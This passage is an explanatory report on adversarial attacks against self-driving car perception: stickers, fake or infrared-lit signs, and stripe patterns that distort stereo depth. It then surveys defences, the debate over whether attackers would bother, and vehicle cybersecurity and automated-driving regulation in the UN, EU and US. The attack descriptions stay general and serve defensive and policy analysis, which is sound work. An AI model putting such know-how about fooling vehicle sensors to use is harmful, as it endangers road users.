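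The announcement says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but gives no error rates. A simple repeated pattern does not always work. In one *DepthVanish* example, such a patch was 7 metres away and was estimated to be at 7.1 metres. More elaborate designs do better. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers a whole vehicle, and reports that it affected driving in tests with Baidu's Apollo system. The design had to account for how the texture looked to both cameras, and it transferred less well to one newer type of depth model.

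The Florida group also developed two defences. One stops conventional software from choosing a wrong match when it detects a repeated pattern, and the other changes how AI models respond to such patterns. The group tested both in simulation and on a real vehicle. The announcement does not mention a test against an attacker who knew about the defences.

Lidar would be a good check here, because stripes don't change how long a laser pulse takes to return. A second ordinary camera is a weaker check. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a scratch on only one lens of a commercial stereo camera made it report a surface about 2 metres away when the real one was 21 metres away. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) also found three previously unknown weaknesses in how thermal cameras process images.

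### Which defence suits which attack

The best defences against sign attacks rely on something the attacker's pattern can't change, such as a map's record of permanent signs or, for infrared attacks, a filter that blocks the light. Double masking still depends on a trained model, but its guarantee covers every pattern on a small enough patch. The evidence for retraining and attack detectors is weaker, because a new search for attack patterns may defeat them.

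| Attack | Most suitable defence | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Small sticker that changes a sign's label | Double masking, or a map | Larger stickers for masking, new or temporary signs for a map |
| Sticker or light that hides a sign | Map of permanent signs | New or temporary signs |
| False sign | Map, as a reason to look for other evidence | False signs that resemble roadworks |
| Infrared light on a sign | Filter on the camera | Visible light |
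| Patch that bends the detected lane | Map of lane lines | Roadworks and out-of-date maps |
| Sound or electromagnetic interference | Detector such as AD² | Attackers who know the detector |
| Stripes that change a stereo distance estimate | Lidar | Objects that also fool lidar |
| Object shaped to fool camera and lidar | A sensor of another kind, such as radar | Objects designed to fool that sensor too |

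Fake signs remain the hardest attack to defend against. A car can compensate for a hidden sign by relying more on its map or on a brief detection, but the more readily it accepts weak evidence of a sign, the easier it is to stop the car with a fake one.

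## The danger in real traffic and the rules that address it, 2018–2026

A defence against altered signs is worth building only if someone is likely to alter one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues doubted that an attacker would bother. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written the 2014 paper on the gradient-sign method.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

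Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign can change the sign in almost any way, including ways that everyone will notice. An adversarial sticker takes a lot of effort and expertise, and it may not work on the car's model. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and hides the sign every time. It works in any light and from any angle, which sticker designers struggle to achieve.

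Stop signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Even the best detectors miss some ordinary signs. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, regardless of attacks, designers must build cars that stay safe when they miss a stop sign. A sticker that hides the sign adds little danger to a car built this way, while a car without this protection is dangerous even when nobody attacks it.

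In the paper, Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised research on defences, most of which assumed that an attacker could change each pixel of a given image only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an invisible change, and found no convincing example. They described the RP2 stickers as "far from subtle".

They also questioned whether a classifier that resists tiny changes is worth having if it reads ordinary stop signs less well. Suppose a fleet makes a million approaches to stop signs a day, ten of them to signs that carry an adversarial pattern. A defence that defeats all ten attacks but lowers accuracy on ordinary signs by 0.1 percentage points would add about 1,000 misreadings a day. By this reasoning, a map of permanent signs is more worthwhile, because it also helps when a sign has fallen over.

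### What an attacker gains from a pattern

A fallen stop sign endangers human drivers too, and one of them will probably report it. An altered sign that people can still read may stay up much longer. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and be easier for the attacker to deny.

To make up for its lower success rate, a pattern that works on a fraction p of approaches has to stay up 1/p times as long as a knocked-over sign stays down. Suppose 20 driverless cars a day pass a junction and rely on their cameras alone to find the stop sign. If someone knocks the sign over and a road crew replaces it after a day, 20 cars miss the stop. A pattern that works on 5% of approaches causes one missed stop a day, so it has to stay up for 20 days to cause as many.

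The sticker experiments did not measure how long an altered sign would last. The danger would also be less even than the average suggests. In the tests on four production cars, each pattern either worked in every run or failed in every run, so a real pattern might fool one model repeatedly and never affect the others.

Unlike a fallen sign, an attack with that unevenness might make only one robotaxi company's cars fail, which could suit an attacker with a grudge against the company.

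One pattern may also affect every car with the same software. This weakens the objection about expertise, because one skilled group could design a pattern for others to print. But identical software also lets the manufacturer correct the error in the whole fleet with one update, if it is willing to. Tesla declined to fix its older hardware after McAfee's test with black tape.

A misread sign is more dangerous in a driverless car than in a supervised one because nobody is behind the wheel to notice the mistake. The same is true of a missing sign, so the absence of a driver gives an attacker no particular reason to use an adversarial pattern rather than remove the sign.

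False signs and road patches can do things that removing a sign can't, such as stopping a car on an open road or steering it out of its lane. But cruder methods, such as an obstacle in the lane or a real stop sign on a portable stand, would also stop most cars, whether a person or software was driving. An adversarial pattern is most useful to someone who wants the software to fail without people nearby noticing.

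### Interference, accidents and the missing record

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The protest is evidence that some people want to stop these cars. It also supports the argument by Gilmer and colleagues that attackers may choose simpler methods than adversarial examples, since the activists needed only a cone.

The groups that misled Teslas and other production cars with stickers, tape and projections were researchers testing the cars. Their results prove that such attacks can work on particular cars, but don't measure how often anyone tries them on strangers. A lack of confirmed attacks would not prove that they are rare, either. A car that runs a stop sign on an empty road leaves no wreck to investigate. After a crash, someone would have to examine the sign as well as the car, and an attacker who used light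 might leave nothing on the sign.

Accidental misreadings are separate evidence of the same weakness. In a brief web search, Gilmer and colleagues found many sellers of shirts with speed limit signs on them. A detector may mistake such a shirt for a roadside sign, even though the wearer intends no attack. The University of Florida group found that the stripes on an ordinary fence can distort a distance estimate. Such accidents matter for safety even if nobody prints an adversarial pattern, and a carmaker can study them without guessing at an attacker's motives.

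### What companies say protects their cars

After the 2025 experiments with written signs, Ismail (2026) asked people in the industry for *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* whether someone could direct a robotaxi with a piece of paper. Mobileye answered that the attack "would only be a concern" for a car that relied on a single vision-language-action model for all its sensing and control. The company says it combines several AI models with mathematically provable safety limits.

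Mobileye's system has a primary component, a fallback and a "guardian" that checks the primary's proposal. In the company's example, the camera, radar and lidar each produce a decision on whether to brake, and the car follows the majority. This is a sensible check for solid obstacles, but it does little for signs, which only the camera can read.

Mobileye's record of how other vehicles behave looks more useful for checking signs. If a new sign appears and other vehicles don't obey it, the system gives it less weight. Human drivers would ignore a false sign that only software can recognise, so their behaviour would soon expose it. The check is weaker on quiet roads, and would also be weaker if most passing cars shared the same software and made the same mistake.

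Ismail writes that a self-driving car that misses an obscured stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. That works only if the other car comes into view in time. A source at a self-driving company told him that no vision-language model yet drives a production car on its own. The source added that all driving depends on trust in the environment, and that human drivers can be fooled too.

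### UN Regulation 155 and the sign outside the car

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. By June 2023, 58 parties to the underlying agreement applied it, according to the regulation's page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United States does not use this system of approval.

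A manufacturer goes through several steps:

1. It shows an approval authority that it has a system for finding and treating cybersecurity risks, from a vehicle's development until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. The certificate lasts for up to three years.
2. For each type of vehicle, it carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, adds protections in proportion to the risks, and tests them.
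3. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high.
4. After approval, the manufacturer watches for new attacks and reports to the authority at least once a year.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, but altered road signs and lane markings are not among them. The table shows the closest entries and the protection that the annex pairs with each.

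| Threat in the annex | Protection paired with it | Use against an altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages, for example between vehicles or from positioning satellites | Check that messages are authentic and intact | None, because an ordinary sign has no digital signature to check |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | None, because a sticker needs no remote access |
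| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | None, because the attacker never touches the car |

The annex makes a more promising suggestion beside its entries on falsified driving data, where it recommends comparing data from different sources to counter manipulation of sensors. Checking the camera against a map would be one way to do that, but the annex doesn't connect the idea with road signs.

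The regulation still covers altered signs by implication. Manufacturers must assess "any other relevant risk" beyond those listed, and find another protection if the listed one is not sufficient. Published tests on production cars make it hard to call the risk irrelevant for a car that brakes or sets its speed by reading signs.

It is unclear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a sign 20 metres from the car. A manufacturer could argue that it doesn't, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats "to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker leaves every component in the car intact. The gearbox example weakens this argument, because a magnet can also give a sensor false information without damaging it, but the magnet acts on the vehicle itself, unlike a sticker on a sign.

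The regulation prescribes no test with altered signs. The authority concentrates its sampling on high risks, and the manufacturer is the first to assess which risks are high. If the manufacturer rates altered signs as a low risk, the authority is less likely to test them. The authority can refuse approval if it finds the assessment or the testing inadequate, but it would need staff who know this research.

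Recent changes to the rules have concentrated on electronic attacks. Governments adopted clearer examples of forged messages in 2023. A British proposal of April 2026 would revise the threat list again. Its summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) mentions forged messages, malicious code and unauthorised access, but not signs or markings.

### The same error under two standards

The regulation cites industry standards as examples of what approval staff should know. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how engineers should manage vehicle cybersecurity risks. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as a camera misreading a worn sign, but excludes cybersecurity threats.

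The division between safety and cybersecurity standards works badly for signs. Sunlight might fade a stop sign so that a detector misses it, and an attacker might print a poster that imitates the fading. The car would make the same mistake both times, but its engineers would deal with the faded sign under ISO 21448 and the poster under ISO/SAE 21434, perhaps in different departments. Each department could reasonably assume that the other had tested the camera on damaged signs.

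The newer ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. All three documents describe processes for engineers to follow, and a manufacturer can't satisfy them by passing one fixed test on a stop sign with stickers on it.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved two parallel texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a Global Technical Regulation that countries build into their own laws, and the other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which participating countries recognise one another's approvals.

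Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations sent the draft to governments on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, summarises the safety standard. An automated system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and must prevent deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This standard is hard to apply to adversarial signs. A competent driver would read most of them correctly, so a car that runs a stop sign because of a few stickers has done worse than a competent driver would. But its manufacturer might argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that particular pattern. That argument would be weak for stickers in general,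 which researchers have written about since 2017, and stronger for a new kind of attack.

The new rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. A safety case is the manufacturer's documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A dedicated test with altered signs would not fit this approach. The flexibility helps here because attackers could design patterns around a fixed set of test stickers, and carmakers could train their models on the same set. But the result depends on whether the manufacturer thinks of the attack and whether the assessor asks about it.

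Monitoring could catch some attacks that the safety case missed. Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and the vehicles must record safety-related data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. If several cars miss the same stop sign in a week, the operator has a reason to inspect the sign. But a car may not detect its own mistake, so someone has to compare its route with a map or review its footage. AUTOCRYPT says the new framework is consistent with Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, which has no entry for altered signs.

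Governments were already discussing changes in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end driving models because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the issues before considering amendments. The Netherlands suggested that manufacturers should have an AI management system covering data, training and updates, which would make separate AI tests on each product unnecessary. Britain pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

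### Europe's own rules

The EU has separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which combine performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer. The manufacturer must demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios", according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Those scenarios could include an altered sign, but the general requirement does not mention one.

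Since July 2024, the EU has required every new car to have a speed assistance system, which determines the speed limit and warns the driver or helps keep the car within it. Manufacturers may use a camera, a map or both to determine the limit, and the driver can override the system. The rule puts sign-reading cameras into many ordinary cars, so a false speed limit could affect more vehicles than before.

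The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming adversarial examples among the attacks that developers of high-risk AI systems must guard against. But it exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of its direct requirements. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Act therefore doesn't yet require carmakers to test their sign recognition against stickers.

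### Federal policy in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no approval authority checks each type first. The United States takes part in the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation, but the new rules don't automatically become American law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of them, and must explain in writing if it can't.

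In that notice, published in January, NHTSA asked for comments on whether the draft's requirements and tests were feasible, whether they conflicted with American standards and how they might affect innovation. Its outline of the draft covers the driving task, safety management, testing and monitoring, and does not mention altered signs.

NHTSA is also adapting older standards to cars without drivers. Its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), for example, concerns a standard on gear selection. These changes remove obstacles to unusual vehicle designs but add no test of how well a car perceives the road.

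In July 2026 NHTSA began to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving and proposed fifteen possible chapters, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. They include chapters on roadworks, safety cases and testing methods, but none on cybersecurity. Comments are due by July 2027, so the final text is unlikely before then. NHTSA could still include altered signs in a chapter on testing.

Companies must also report certain incidents involving automated driving and Level 2 systems. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew this requirement for three years, with less paperwork and more focus on safety-critical information. These reports could reveal a series of unexplained failures to stop at stop signs, but identifying an attack would also require inspecting the signs.
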